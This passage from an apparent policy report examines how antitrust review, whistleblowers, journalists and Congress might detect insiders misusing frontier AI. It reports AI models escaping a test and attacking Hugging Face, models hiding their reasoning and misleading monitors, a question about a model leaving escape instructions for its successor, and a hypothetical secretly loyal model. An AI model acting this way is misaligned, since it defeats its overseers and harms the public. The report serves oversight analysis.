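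Companies returned to the old HSR merger filing form on 19 March 2026, though the agencies can still request the information missing from it during the waiting period (National Law Review, *Fifth Circuit Lifts Stay on Court Order Vacating New HSR Form*, 2026). The FTC's appeal is on hold until 31 December while the FTC considers a new rule. Mondaq expects any new form to take effect in early to mid-2028. More officials are also getting copies of the filings. Washington and Colorado now require companies to send them to the state attorney general, California will do so from 2027, and the Department of War has required copies of some filings since February 2026.

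### Questions without an accusation

The FTC can also question a company that is not making an acquisition, without alleging that anyone has broken the law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets it order a company to answer written questions about its "organization, business, conduct, practices, management" and its relations with other companies.

In January 2024 the FTC sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. The staff report, *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), came out a year later and examined three partnerships. By public accounts, Microsoft had invested $13.75 billion in OpenAI, Amazon $8 billion in Anthropic, and Google $2.55 billion in Anthropic.

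The staff found that the cloud companies had gained significant equity and some revenue-sharing rights. They also had, to varying degrees, rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to receive exclusive treatment. The developers had to spend much of the money on their investor's cloud services, which the report calls "circular spending". The staff worried that these terms could keep computing power and engineers from other developers, make it expensive for a developer to change cloud supplier, and give the cloud companies sensitive information about a competitor.

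Some of that information would be useful to anyone watching for misuse by insiders. The cloud companies could get data on how the models performed and what infrastructure the developers needed, and the partners could sometimes place engineers in each other's companies. An Amazon engineer working alongside Anthropic's staff might notice an odd project that no auditor would find. But the FTC was studying competition, so it treated this access as a possible problem. It also combined or anonymised much of what it learned to protect trade secrets.

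The report did not assess whether anyone had acted illegally. The information the companies provided ended in September 2024, and the report's figures are already out of date because Amazon has since more than doubled its investment in Anthropic. Andrew Ferguson, then a commissioner and now the FTC's chair, dissented from part of the report in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson* (2025).

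The FTC's power under section 6(b) may matter more than this use of it. Nothing in the section's wording obviously prevents the FTC from asking a developer which people may give orders to its unreleased models, or how it divides its computing power between projects, and the agency's 2026 inquiry into AI safety could include such questions. No SEC form requires companies to disclose either. The weakness of the 6(b) process is that companies write their own answers, and collecting answers took eight months in 2024.

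### Growth and deals that need no filing

Much of the insiders' head start in assets grows without a merger. A developer that trains a stronger model, hires engineers one at a time or builds a data centre does not have to report it under the HSR Act. The Act also exempts goods bought in the ordinary course of business, so a developer can usually buy billions of dollars' worth of chips without filing a notification.

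A company can also get most of what it wants from a start-up without buying it. It pays to license the technology and hires the founders and engineers, and the start-up carries on with fewer people. Lawyers call this a reverse acqui-hire. The manual *Mergers and Acquisitions* notes that an exclusive licence may count as an acquisition under the HSR Act, so a buyer who wants to avoid filing has a reason to choose a non-exclusive one. Hiring people does not normally require a filing either, since a company does not own its employees. In March 2026 the agencies asked for public comments on whether to make these deals reportable, but any change would probably have to wait for the new rule.

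Other buyers have allegedly kept the price just below the threshold. Edwards Lifesciences, which makes heart valves, bought a start-up called JC Medical for $115 million plus about $1.8 million in later payments, when the threshold was $119.5 million. It also promised to invest $25 million in the seller. According to National Law Review's *Companies Affected by Massive Mergers*, the government alleged that this investment was partly payment for the start-up. In November 2026 the two companies agreed to pay $12 million without admitting wrongdoing, the largest penalty ever for failing to file. Bracewell's *FTC Announces HSR Notification Threshold and Filing Fee Increases for 2026* gives the maximum penalty in January as $53,088 a day. That is about $19 million a year, which is trivial for a company that spends billions on computing. The greater risk for such a company is that the agencies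 can sue to undo a deal even if it was never reportable.

The legal test is a more basic limitation. Section 7 of the Clayton Act forbids acquisitions that may substantially lessen competition or tend to create a monopoly. Under section 2 of the Sherman Act, a company may become a monopoly by making a better product or by luck, but not by shutting out rivals. Some lawyers have wanted antitrust to consider political power as well. Robert Pitofsky, who later chaired the FTC, argued for this in *The Political Content of Antitrust* (1979). Courts have since concentrated on prices, output, quality and innovation.

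An executive's plan to use his company's AI against the government would be irrelevant to a merger case unless it also harmed competition. A DOJ lawyer who found the plan in the company's documents could refer it to prosecutors. But the lawyer would have requested those documents to learn about markets and rivals, and an executive would have little reason to mention such a plan in files on those subjects.

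### Nvidia, SpaceX and the licence-and-hire deals

Nvidia, which designs most of the chips used for AI, agreed in September 2026 to buy Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share open AI models, for $12.93 billion. The DOJ has asked whether the deal would give Nvidia control of a basic distribution point for AI and whether Nvidia could use the platform to harm rivals, according to two unnamed people cited in *Exclusive-US DOJ is inquiring about Nvidia's purchase of Hugging Face, sources say*, a Reuters report on NDTV. As of late October, the DOJ was still asking questions and had not challenged the deal, which Nvidia expects to complete in the first half of 2027.

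SpaceX moved much faster with Cursor, a popular AI coding assistant. In April 2026 it announced that it had the right either to buy the company or to pay $10 billion to work with it, according to Associated Press' *SpaceX buys AI coding startup Cursor for $60 billion* (2026). It signed the $60 billion merger agreement in June and completed the deal on 14 August, according to Business Standard's *Elon Musk's SpaceX completes $60 billion acquisition of AI startup Cursor*. In-depth reviews usually take several months, so the agencies probably did not carry one out, but the filings are confidential, so it is hard to be sure.

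A longer review might have achieved little. The HSR Act prevents a buyer from taking control before the waiting period ends, but two independent companies may work together under a contract. SpaceX and Cursor had teamed up on training in April, according to Asianet Newsable's *SPCX Cracks A $60B Deal Within Days Of Nasdaq Debut*. They released a joint model, Grok 4.5, a month before the merger closed, and by then Cursor was using SpaceX's data centres.

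Nvidia's deal with Groq, a chip start-up unrelated to SpaceX's Grok models, shows how much the form of a transaction matters. Tom's Hardware's *Dept of Justice reportedly probes Nvidia* says that Nvidia "bought" Groq for $20 billion in December 2025, while NDTV describes an agreement to license Groq's technology and hire its engineers. Groq called the licence non-exclusive. The DOJ has still looked into the deal as part of a wider investigation of Nvidia's conduct, to find out whether Nvidia offered more of its scarce chips to customers who also bought Groq processors. The agencies can investigate an arrangement that avoids notification, but by the time they ask about it, the engineers may have been working for their new employer for months.

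Authorities in Europe have gone further in treating such arrangements as mergers. In March 2024, Microsoft paid about $650 million to license the models of Inflection, an AI start-up, and hire most of its staff. In September, the UK's Competition and Markets Authority ruled that taking on the team together with its know-how amounted to a merger, but cleared it because it found no likely harm to competition. Germany's cartel office also considered it a merger but could not review it because Inflection did too little business in Germany. The European Commission dropped the matter after the EU's highest court limited the Commission's power to review small deals referred by national authorities.

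The CMA can also intervene after a deal has closed. When Kpler, a shipping-data company, bought the maritime business of the satellite company Spire in April 2025, the CMA made Kpler run that business separately during the investigation, according to The Maritime Executive's *Kpler Closes Spire Maritime Acquisition as UK Proceeds with Investigation* (2025). Such an order would be useful against a licence-and-hire deal, which can otherwise be completed before anyone reviews it.

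The CMA has been more cautious about the largest AI companies. It counted more than 90 partnerships and investments linking the same few technology companies but had taken no formal action on them by December 2025, according to *Nvidia is Building a Shield of Concentrated Power* (Kirkwood, 2025). It also spent 15 months considering whether Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI was a merger, and decided in March 2025 that it was not.

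### How long a break-up takes

The most relevant cases suggest that a government relying on antitrust could easily act too late to stop an AI company, as in Forethought's break-up scenario.

| Case | Complaint | Outcome in the trial court | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOJ against AT&T, telephones | November 1974 | Settlement in January 1982, break-up in January 1984 | 9 years 1 month |
| DOJ against Google, search | October 2020 | Google lost in August 2024; in September 2025 the judge restricted its contracts but refused to make it sell its browser, Chrome | 4 years 10 months |
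| FTC against Meta, social networks | December 2020 | Meta won in November 2025 | 4 years 11 months |

The Google and Meta cases were both appealed in early 2026, so neither outcome was final. The times also leave out the investigations before the complaints. In the Meta case, the FTC wanted to undo Meta's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and WhatsApp in 2014. The FTC had reviewed the Instagram deal in 2012 and let it through. Thirteen years later, the judge found that Meta did not have a monopoly because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube.

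An AI company could change far more than that during a lawsuit. Four months after the FTC sued Facebook, the judge had not yet decided whether the case could go ahead. If AI research sped up as Davidson thinks possible, AI could make three years' worth of progress in that time.

The comparison is limited because Google and Meta were ordinary commercial defendants, and the courts had no reason to hurry. A government that believed a company was about to seize power would presumably use the police, emergency powers or the army before it filed an antitrust suit. But it would first have to believe this, and a company that had only become dominant in many industries would look much like the defendants in the table.

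Antitrust works faster against a merger than against a monopoly because the merging companies have to wait before completing the deal. Nvidia agreed in September 2020 to buy Arm, a British chip designer, for $40 billion. Next INpact's *Rachat d'ARM par NVIDIA* reported in 2021 that the British government, the European Commission and the FTC had all begun to examine the deal. The FTC sued in December 2021, and Nvidia gave up two months later, 17 months after the agreement, without a court ruling. In a monopoly case the delay helps the company, which usually carries on as before until a judge orders it to stop.

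### What delay and document demands achieve

The Arm deal supports the common argument that antitrust, though slow, constrains a company long before any judgment. Executives spend time on the case, lawyers warn them off certain deals, and staff assume that a judge may one day read their emails. Bill Gates said in 2019 that if the government's antitrust case had not distracted him, Microsoft would have put more effort into its phone software and might have beaten Google's Android. This is weak evidence, because he was explaining his own failure. Microsoft also gave up its observer's seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, while regulators were examining the partnership, though it said it no longer needed the seat.

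Nvidia's recent history is evidence against this reply. The DOJ has been investigating its conduct since the Biden administration. During that time, Nvidia has bought Run:ai and SchedMD, whose software helps run large groups of chips, made the Groq deal, and agreed to buy Hugging Face. It promised to keep SchedMD's software open to everyone, and it says Hugging Face will keep working with other chip companies. The investigation may have contributed to these promises, but Nvidia also needs to reassure its customers.

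The document demands can produce evidence that nobody outside the company would otherwise see, and a company under investigation has a legal duty to preserve its records. Even so, for years while Google was under investigation, it left its employees' internal chats set to delete automatically after a day unless somebody turned the history on. The judge in the search case sharply criticised Google for avoiding a paper trail but imposed no penalty for it. Insiders with something worse to hide could do the same and present it as company policy.

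The best case for antitrust as a safeguard is that it keeps rivals in business, which helps even if the agencies detect no wrongdoing. Forethought considers the risk of a coup significantly higher if only one project is developing frontier AI, and it wants armed forces to buy their AI from several suppliers. Rival companies could notice a sudden lead, sell the government an alternative or help it check a suspicious model. However, Forethought still considers the risk serious when several companies are about equally capable. Stopping mergers also does not always protect rivalry. The Cursor deal gave SpaceX a widely used product that had relied on models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but it also strengthened a developer that had few business customers and was trying to catch up with both.

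## Whistleblowers and journalists

Investors and antitrust lawyers depend on the records a company gives them, but employees see the work itself, and some know which records would matter. An engineer at a frontier developer might notice a training run that isn't on any schedule, or an access list that gives one executive sole use of a model. Neither would normally appear in a registration statement or a merger filing.

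### How an employee comes to speak

An engineer will blow the whistle only if she sees enough to become suspicious, and most people in a large company know only their own part of the work. She may know that a job used 5,000 chips for a week but not what it was for. She also has to decide that the job was wrong. AI companies keep many projects secret for ordinary commercial reasons, so she will probably assume that this is one of them.

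If an employee does suspect something, most of the benefit of speaking up would go to strangers. She could lose her job, shares she has not yet received, perhaps her visa, and her prospects at the handful of other companies that do the same work.

An employee who suspects wrongdoing can tell a manager, a regulator or a reporter. A manager can correct an honest mistake the same day, but may be part of the scheme or pass her name to somebody who is. Many people go to their manager first, which gives a guilty executive time to destroy evidence. A regulator can demand documents and will usually try to keep her name confidential, but an investigation may take years. A reporter can inform the public within weeks but cannot order anybody to stop, and US law gives an employee of a private company little protection if she goes to the press.

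### Who exposes corporate fraud

In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2009; published in the *Journal of Finance* in 2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales counted who had exposed frauds at large US companies between 1996 and 2004. They started with 2,171 shareholder class actions, kept those against US companies with at least $750 million in assets, and dropped suits that judges had dismissed or companies had settled for less than $3 million. That left 216 cases, including Enron and WorldCom. Nearly all ended in settlements without an admission of guilt, so strictly speaking the frauds are alleged.

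The researchers read about 800 news articles for each case to find out who first exposed it. In 64 cases it was the company itself, usually after a change of management or a financial crisis. Outsiders and employees exposed the other 152.

| Who exposed the fraud | Share of the 152 cases |
|---|---|
| Employees | 17% |
| Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls | 14.5% |
| Financial analysts | about 14% |
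| Journalists | 13% |
| Regulators of the company's industry | 13% |
| Auditors | 10.5% |
| SEC | 7% |
| Shareholders | 3% |
| Investors' lawyers | 3% |

The SEC and shareholders, the main watchers under securities law, together exposed only a tenth of these frauds. Employees and industry regulators exposed more, probably because they came across evidence in their normal work. The table may understate the employees' share, since a reporter or short seller who got a secret tip from an employee would usually receive the credit.

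Journalists matter most in big cases. When Dyck and colleagues weighted the frauds by the fines and settlements that followed, the journalists' share rose to almost a quarter. Daily newspapers exposed 11 of the frauds, and the *Wall Street Journal* and the *New York Times* accounted for ten of those. This is encouraging for press scrutiny of frontier developers, which are large and famous and interest both papers.

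Money also had a large effect on whether employees exposed fraud. The False Claims Act lets a private person sue over fraud against the US government and keep 15 to 30% of what the government recovers. Three whistleblowers in the sample received $35 million, $35 million and $70 million under the act, after waiting five to ten years. In health care, where companies bill the government heavily, employees exposed 41% of the frauds, against 14% in other industries. The 41% works out to only about nine of 22 cases, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain. But the effect remained after the researchers allowed for how regulated and how hierarchical each industry was, and health care had a smaller share of frivolous suits than other industries.

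An AI company would arguably be committing this type of fraud if it sold the government a model with a secret loyalty while promising that the model was secure. An engineer who knew about it could sue and might become rich. She would have no such claim if the company misused a model it had never sold to the government.

Of the employees in the study who spoke up and gave their names, 82% said they had lost their job, quit under pressure or had their duties significantly changed. Many others stayed anonymous (the paper gives both 37% and 45%). Congress strengthened job protection for whistleblowers in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but the share of cases exposed by employees then fell from 18% to 13%, though the researchers had little data from those later years. They suggest that keeping a job does little to make up for hostile colleagues and a stalled career, and doesn't help if the company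 goes bankrupt.

The study covers only frauds that somebody eventually exposed, so it cannot show how many employees knew of a fraud and kept quiet.

### What happens when a newspaper closes

*When the local newspaper leaves town* (Heese, Pérez-Cavazos and Peter, 2022) examines whether reporters deter misconduct. It compares company sites in areas where a local newspaper had closed with sites elsewhere, before and after the closure. The data cover 26,450 violations that US federal agencies penalised at 10,647 plants, shops and other sites of listed companies between 2000 and 2017.

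In the three years after a local newspaper closed, violations rose by 1.1% and penalties by 15.2%. These figures include only violations that agencies caught, so the true increase may be larger. Penalties rose much more than violations, which suggests that the offences became more serious.

Heese and colleagues present good evidence that local economic decline does not explain both the newspaper closures and the increase in misconduct. The increase was concentrated at sites belonging to large or much-covered companies, although less prominent companies in the same counties faced the same local economy. It was also concentrated in counties that had only one newspaper. The result held for closures linked to the arrival of Craigslist, a website that took away newspapers' classified advertising.

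This is the best evidence here that reporters prevent misconduct as well as expose it, but it applies only loosely to frontier developers, which the national press already follows. A later study, *When the Headlines Fade, the Story Goes On*, found that journalists thought national newspapers, analysts and rating agencies could partly replace a lost local paper. The violations in question, such as pollution and unsafe workplaces, also tend to have witnesses outside the company, whereas people living beside a data centre cannot tell who is directing the computing inside it.

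Companies push back against reporters too. Before *Fortune* published its first critical article on Enron, the chief executive called the reporter unethical, three executives flew to New York to persuade her editors that she was wrong, and the chairman phoned the managing editor. Officials may also act against reporters. In Germany, the financial regulator filed a criminal complaint against two journalists who had questioned the accounts of the payments company Wirecard.

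### The chance that somebody talks

Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, proposed a formula for how long a group can keep a secret. David Robert Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that hoaxes involving hundreds of thousands of scientists would quickly fall apart. For a group of constant size, the formula is:

L = 1 − e^(−t × [1 − (1 − p)^N])

Here L is the chance that the secret has come out after t years, N is the number of people who know it, and p is each person's chance of leaking it in a given year, on purpose or by accident. The part in square brackets is the chance that at least one of them leaks it in a year, which Grimes treats as a steady yearly rate of exposure.

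Grimes estimated p from three exposed secrets, assuming that the chance of exposure had reached at least 50% by the time each came out. Edward Snowden revealed the PRISM surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA) after about six years, and Grimes assumed that all 30,000 NSA staff knew of it. That gives p = 0.00000409, or about four in a million. The Tuskegee experiment, in which US officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis, gives nearly the same rate, with 6,700 people and 25 years. A scandal over unsound forensic tests at the FBI, with 500 people and six years, gives p = 0.000245, about 60 times the PRISM figure.

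For 5,000 people over three years at the lowest rate, the calculation is as follows:

(1 − 0.00000409)^5,000 = 0.9798

1 − 0.9798 = 0.0202

L = 1 − e^(−3 × 0.0202) = 0.059, or 5.9%

The same calculation for smaller groups, and for the FBI rate, gives these chances of exposure within three years:

| People who know | Lowest rate (PRISM) | Highest rate (FBI) |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5.9% | 88% |
| 500 | 0.61% | 29% |
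| 5 | 0.006% | 0.37% |

Three days after Grimes published the formula, a reader pointed out in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section* (nmrqip, 2016) that he had applied it to a changing number of conspirators, although it works only for a constant number. As a result, some of his graphs showed the chance that a secret had already come out falling over time, which is impossible. Grimes accepted the point and, in *Correction* (Grimes, 2016), replaced the equation with one that adds up the risk over the whole period. The error does not affect the table above, which assumes a constant number of conspirators.

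Another commenter, Martin Robbins, objected that nobody can derive a general leak rate from three cases, especially when one rate is more than 50 times the others. The journal's editor replied that three estimates were better than none. Robbins has the stronger case if the purpose is to forecast, because answers to the same question differ as widely as 5.9% and 88%.

The number of people who knew each secret is just as doubtful. Grimes deliberately chose high numbers so that his leak rates would be low. If only 300 people had known the full extent of PRISM, its rate would be 100 times higher, above even the FBI rate. But all three secrets came out, and including secrets that never did would lower the rate. The formula also limits the chance of exposure within three years to 95%, even if a million people know, because the part in brackets cannot exceed 1.

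Grimes also assumed that a single leak exposes the secret, but two of his cases show that telling the wrong person may achieve nothing. Frederic Whitehurst wrote hundreds of letters to his superiors at the FBI between 1992 and 1997, and they ignored him. Peter Buxtun, who worked for the US Public Health Service, objected to the Tuskegee experiment inside the agency in the mid-1960s. The experiment continued until he took the story to a reporter in 1972.

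### Replacing witnesses with AI

Under the formula, if replacing staff with AI cut the number of witnesses from 5,000 to 5, the chance of exposure within three years would fall about a thousandfold at the lowest leak rate and about 240-fold at the highest. Both leak rates are unreliable, but at any constant rate, fewer witnesses would make exposure less likely.

However, N counts only the people who know about a project, who may be far fewer than the company's staff. An executive who can hide a project from all but five of his 5,000 employees does not lower N by dismissing the rest. Automation helps him most with work that would otherwise need many knowing participants, such as training a model to obey him secretly and getting it past the company's security reviews.

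Grimes modelled only leaks from within the group, so the formula also leaves out people who discover the secret without being in on it. In a company of 5,000, a security analyst might investigate a strange login, or an engineer might ask why her computing job was waiting for chips. If AI systems did this work on the executive's orders, they would remove these accidental witnesses too, so the formula probably understates how much automation would help him.

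Dismissed staff can still talk about what they know, and some would have a new grievance. Grimes thought that rapidly removing members of a conspiracy would probably cause panic and make the rest more likely to leak. Employees who had never heard of the plot would still know that the company had suddenly replaced its safety team, and this alone might interest a reporter.

An AI system might also report wrongdoing. Anthropic reported in May 2025 that its model Claude Opus 4 sometimes contacted the media or the police when testers gave it evidence of serious wrongdoing, access to suitable tools and an instruction to take initiative. A plotting executive would risk being reported by such a model. But if he controlled its training, he could try to remove this tendency, which he could not do with an engineer.

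### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI used exit agreements to keep many former employees quiet. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that the company had asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it or mention that the agreement existed. Those who refused to sign risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, refused, although he thought doing so would cost his family about 85% of its wealth.

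Sam Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares, and that OpenAI had never carried it out. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to do so. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI told former employees that it would not enforce the agreements.

In June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked AI companies to drop such agreements and to let staff report dangers anonymously to the board, regulators and independent experts. In July, the *Washington Post* reported that whistleblowers had complained to the SEC. They alleged that OpenAI had required staff to give up their right to whistleblower rewards and to get the company's consent before giving information to regulators.

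Once the press had the documents, OpenAI changed its policy faster than any of the regulators in the antitrust cases could have forced it to. But this was an easy concession, because OpenAI needed the goodwill of the researchers it was trying to hire and lost little by abandoning the agreements. An executive close to seizing power would have less reason to care about a critical article.

### What the law protects now

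The complaint to the SEC relied on Rule 21F-17, which the agency adopted in 2011. According to Jenner & Block's *Key Takeaways from the SEC’s Latest Enforcement Sweep*, the rule forbids anyone to impede a person from reporting a possible securities violation to the agency's staff, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. It applies to private companies as well as listed ones.

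The penalties are small. In May 2026, the shoe retailer Foot Locker agreed to pay $148,000 over agreements signed by about 148 departing employees, or about $1,000 per agreement, according to *SEC Enforcement* (2026), a post for corporate lawyers. Regulatory Oversight's *SEC Foot Locker Order Underscores Continued Focus on Whistleblower Protections* (2026) says this was the first such case under the SEC's current chair, Paul Atkins, and interprets it as a sign that the agency will keep enforcing the rule.

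The SEC also offers whistleblowers 10 to 30% of the money it collects in cases worth more than $1 million. It paid no awards in the last three months of 2025, according to Jacobin's *Trump's SEC Is Moving to Silence Investor Whistleblowers* (2026). Jacobin is a socialist magazine hostile to the administration, and a government shutdown took up nearly half of that quarter. But Atkins has complained of "perverse incentives" in the programme, and an engineer deciding whether to risk her career might reasonably expect less from it than before.

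Securities law protects employees who report violations of it. Sarbanes-Oxley covers staff of listed companies who tell a manager, a federal agency or Congress about suspected fraud on shareholders, so Anthropic's employees gained this protection when the company registered its shares. OpenAI's employees will not have it until their company lists. The law does not protect employees who take their concerns to the press. Boeing dismissed two auditors who had spoken to a Seattle newspaper, and in 2011 the federal appeals court that covers California ruled that Sarbanes-Oxley did not protect them.

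California's SB 53 extends whistleblower protection beyond fraud. A frontier developer may not punish a covered employee for reporting a breach of the act or a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, and it may not use a contract to prevent such a report. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates on the investigation to anyone who uses it. They must share the reports with officers and directors each quarter, but not with an officer or director whom the employee has accused.

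The act has three gaps that would matter to the engineer:

- It covers only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, and she looks after chips. She may have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of suspected lawbreaking.
- She may report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, her manager or a colleague with power to investigate. The list does not include reporters or independent safety organisations.
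- A catastrophic risk means a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, through causes such as weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its developer's control. An executive who quietly made a model loyal to himself might not create a risk of this type until he used it.

A federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, could close some of these gaps. Senators from both parties introduced it on 15 May 2025, according to U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025). It would protect employees and independent contractors who report security vulnerabilities or violations involving AI to their employer, a regulator, the Justice Department or Congress, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, judged that the bill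 met most of the requirements of a strong law. But they warned that it might not cover evaluators whom a developer hires to test its models, or employees who report breaches of state AI laws. The bill was still in committee in July 2026.

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 offers broader protection, and since 2 August 2026 it has covered breaches of the EU's AI Act. It also protects former employees and contractors, and an employer that punishes a whistleblower has to prove that it had another reason. It can protect someone who goes to the press if she has already reported to the authorities and they have failed to act, usually within three months. She may go to the press at once if she reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger or that the authorities may be colluding with the wrongdoer. The collusion exception would fit a plot involving officials well, but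 an engineer in San Francisco probably could not rely on it, because the directive mainly protects people who work in the EU.

US trade-secret law has a similar limit. Since 2016 it has protected people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer to report a suspected crime, but someone who gives the same secret to a newspaper could still be sued.

### Warnings and disclosures in 2026

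Much of what people call AI whistleblowing reveals no hidden facts. In September 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that the company and OpenAI were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* reported that his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, and Senator Bernie Sanders said he would propose a law to pause AI development. Barrett's *AI safety shake-up* (2026) had reported similar resignations at both companies in February.

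When an employee resigns and gives a general warning, the public learns that an expert who has seen the work is frightened. The warning can influence politics, and the employee can usually give it without breaking a confidentiality agreement. But outsiders learn nothing they could check, and the company loses someone who might have noticed something later.

*OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, *New York Times*, 29 September 2026) reported facts that the public could not have learned from a resignation letter. It described emails in which two OpenAI employees told top executives that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as fast as possible so that the models could come out on time. The employees said that OpenAI added no security measures.

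A court or congressional committee could use the emails to establish what the executives knew and when. But employees sent them months before OpenAI's models broke out of a test in July and attacked Hugging Face, and the *New York Times* described them more than two months after the attack. The public therefore learned of the weakness too late to help prevent the attack, although insiders had detected it in time. The newspaper also has its own dispute with OpenAI, which it sued over copyright in December 2023, but the emails are evidence regardless of its motives.

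Employees had another reason to be careful in early October, when, according to Common Dreams' *'Looks Like They're Firing Whistleblowers'*, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation. OpenAI said that they had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It did not identify the organisation or the information, so outsiders cannot judge whether the researchers exposed a danger or were careless with trade secrets. SB 53 might not have protected them in either case, because an outside safety organisation is not on its list. Koch (2026) argued in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* that the dismissals showed the risk of that approach. Koch is not a neutral source, because he helps AI whistleblowers and co-wrote the analysis of the federal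 bill.

Some people continued to speak out after the dismissals. On 24 November, five days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), which drew on more than two dozen sources. Some of the unreleased models had hidden how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them, according to a summary in IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*. The sources said that the systems had been difficult or even impossible to control in some tests. OpenAI replied that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that it might hold a model back even if doing so hurt the company, but that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

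In the S-1 passages that reporters had quoted, Anthropic warned in general terms that models were getting better at concealing their objectives. The sources in the Axios report were more specific, describing deception in actual tests. But the summary includes no model names or documents that an outsider could use to check the claims.

It also suggests that AI workers leak far more readily than Grimes's rates would predict. If the two companies had 20,000 employees between them and 24 of them spoke to Axios, the rate was about one in 830, nearly 300 times the PRISM rate and five times the FBI rate. But some of the sources may not have been employees, and all of them were talking about fears that many colleagues shared. Five people an executive had chosen for their loyalty would probably be much less likely to talk.

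Members of Congress reacted the same day. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, who so far had spoken mostly to a reporter and without giving their names.

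## Hearings, investigations and laws that apply only to large developers

Casar could invite the AI companies' employees to speak, but he could not make them or their chief executives testify. His party was in the minority, and in Congress the majority holds almost all the power to compel witnesses.

### What a congressional committee can do

A congressional inquiry usually begins with a letter asking for information. Any member can send one, and a company can legally ignore it. But if the company answers an authorised committee investigation, deliberately lying is a crime even if the answer isn't given under oath.

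A subpoena is an order to produce documents or appear as a witness. Most House committee chairs can issue one alone, while many Senate committees require a vote or the consent of the senior minority member. Witnesses who lie under oath commit perjury, which carries up to five years in prison.

A company has few grounds for refusing a congressional subpoena. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), the Supreme Court held that a congressional inquiry must serve a legislative purpose and may not expose private affairs merely for the sake of exposure. Questions about AI safety easily meet that test, since Congress could legislate on the subject. A company, unlike its executives, has no right against self-incrimination. Trade secrecy is no defence, and committees do not accept that lawyer-client confidentiality binds them, though they often negotiate over it.

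If somebody still refuses to comply with a subpoena, the full House or Senate can vote to hold that person in contempt and refer the case to the Justice Department. The maximum sentence is a year in jail, but the department decides whether to prosecute. In 2022 it declined to charge two former aides to President Trump whom the House had held in contempt. The Senate can instead ask a federal court to enforce its subpoena, as it did against the chief executive of Backpage, a classified-advertising website. A subcommittee subpoenaed him in October 2015, the Senate voted 96–0 in March 2016 to go to court, and the Supreme Court rejected his last request for delay that September, 11 months after the subpoena.

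Congress cannot fine a developer or order it to stop training a model, unless it passes a law that does so.

### What hearings produce

*Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (Leach, 2026) groups by theme the statements made in 15 hours of testimony at the six "Oversight of AI" hearings, which a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Ten of the witnesses represented the technology industry. Leach gives the total number of witnesses as 21 in one place and 16 in another, so the industry's share was either just under half or a little over 60%.

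Leach found three beliefs that industry witnesses promoted and senators shared: that AI will bring enormous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it. Senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats. Sam Altman said at the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the second, the subcommittee's chair, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses". Blumenthal also dismissed some experts' request for a pause in AI development because he didn't think a pause would happen.

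The study is better evidence of what senators believed than of where they got their beliefs. For example, Leach quotes an Nvidia executive and then Senator Cory Booker saying that the AI genie is out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and the executive at the third. Leach is also a firm critic of the industry, and she had no record of the senators' views from before the hearings.

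The hearings did bring out some useful facts. At the last one, in September 2024, the former OpenAI engineer William Saunders testified that for long periods he and hundreds of other engineers could have bypassed the company's access controls and stolen its most advanced models. Investors would have struggled to learn this from any financial report. Congress did not act on his testimony. Blumenthal and the subcommittee's senior Republican, Josh Hawley, had proposed in September 2023 that an independent body license advanced models, but no such law has passed.

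### What the inquiries of 2026 have obtained

Both senators were back at a hearing on AI in September 2026, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face. House Democrats had already sent the company 23 questions. *Congress sends OpenAI 23 questions and a 24 August deadline* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that one was whether any model had left instructions to help its successor escape its constraints. The Democrats also wanted the company's incident logs. OpenAI handed over some of the logs a week late, according to Mother Jones' *Don't be fooled—Congress isn't cracking down on OpenAI* (2026), whose publisher is suing OpenAI over copyright. Stanciuc reported that only the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, could have had the chief executives questioned under oath.

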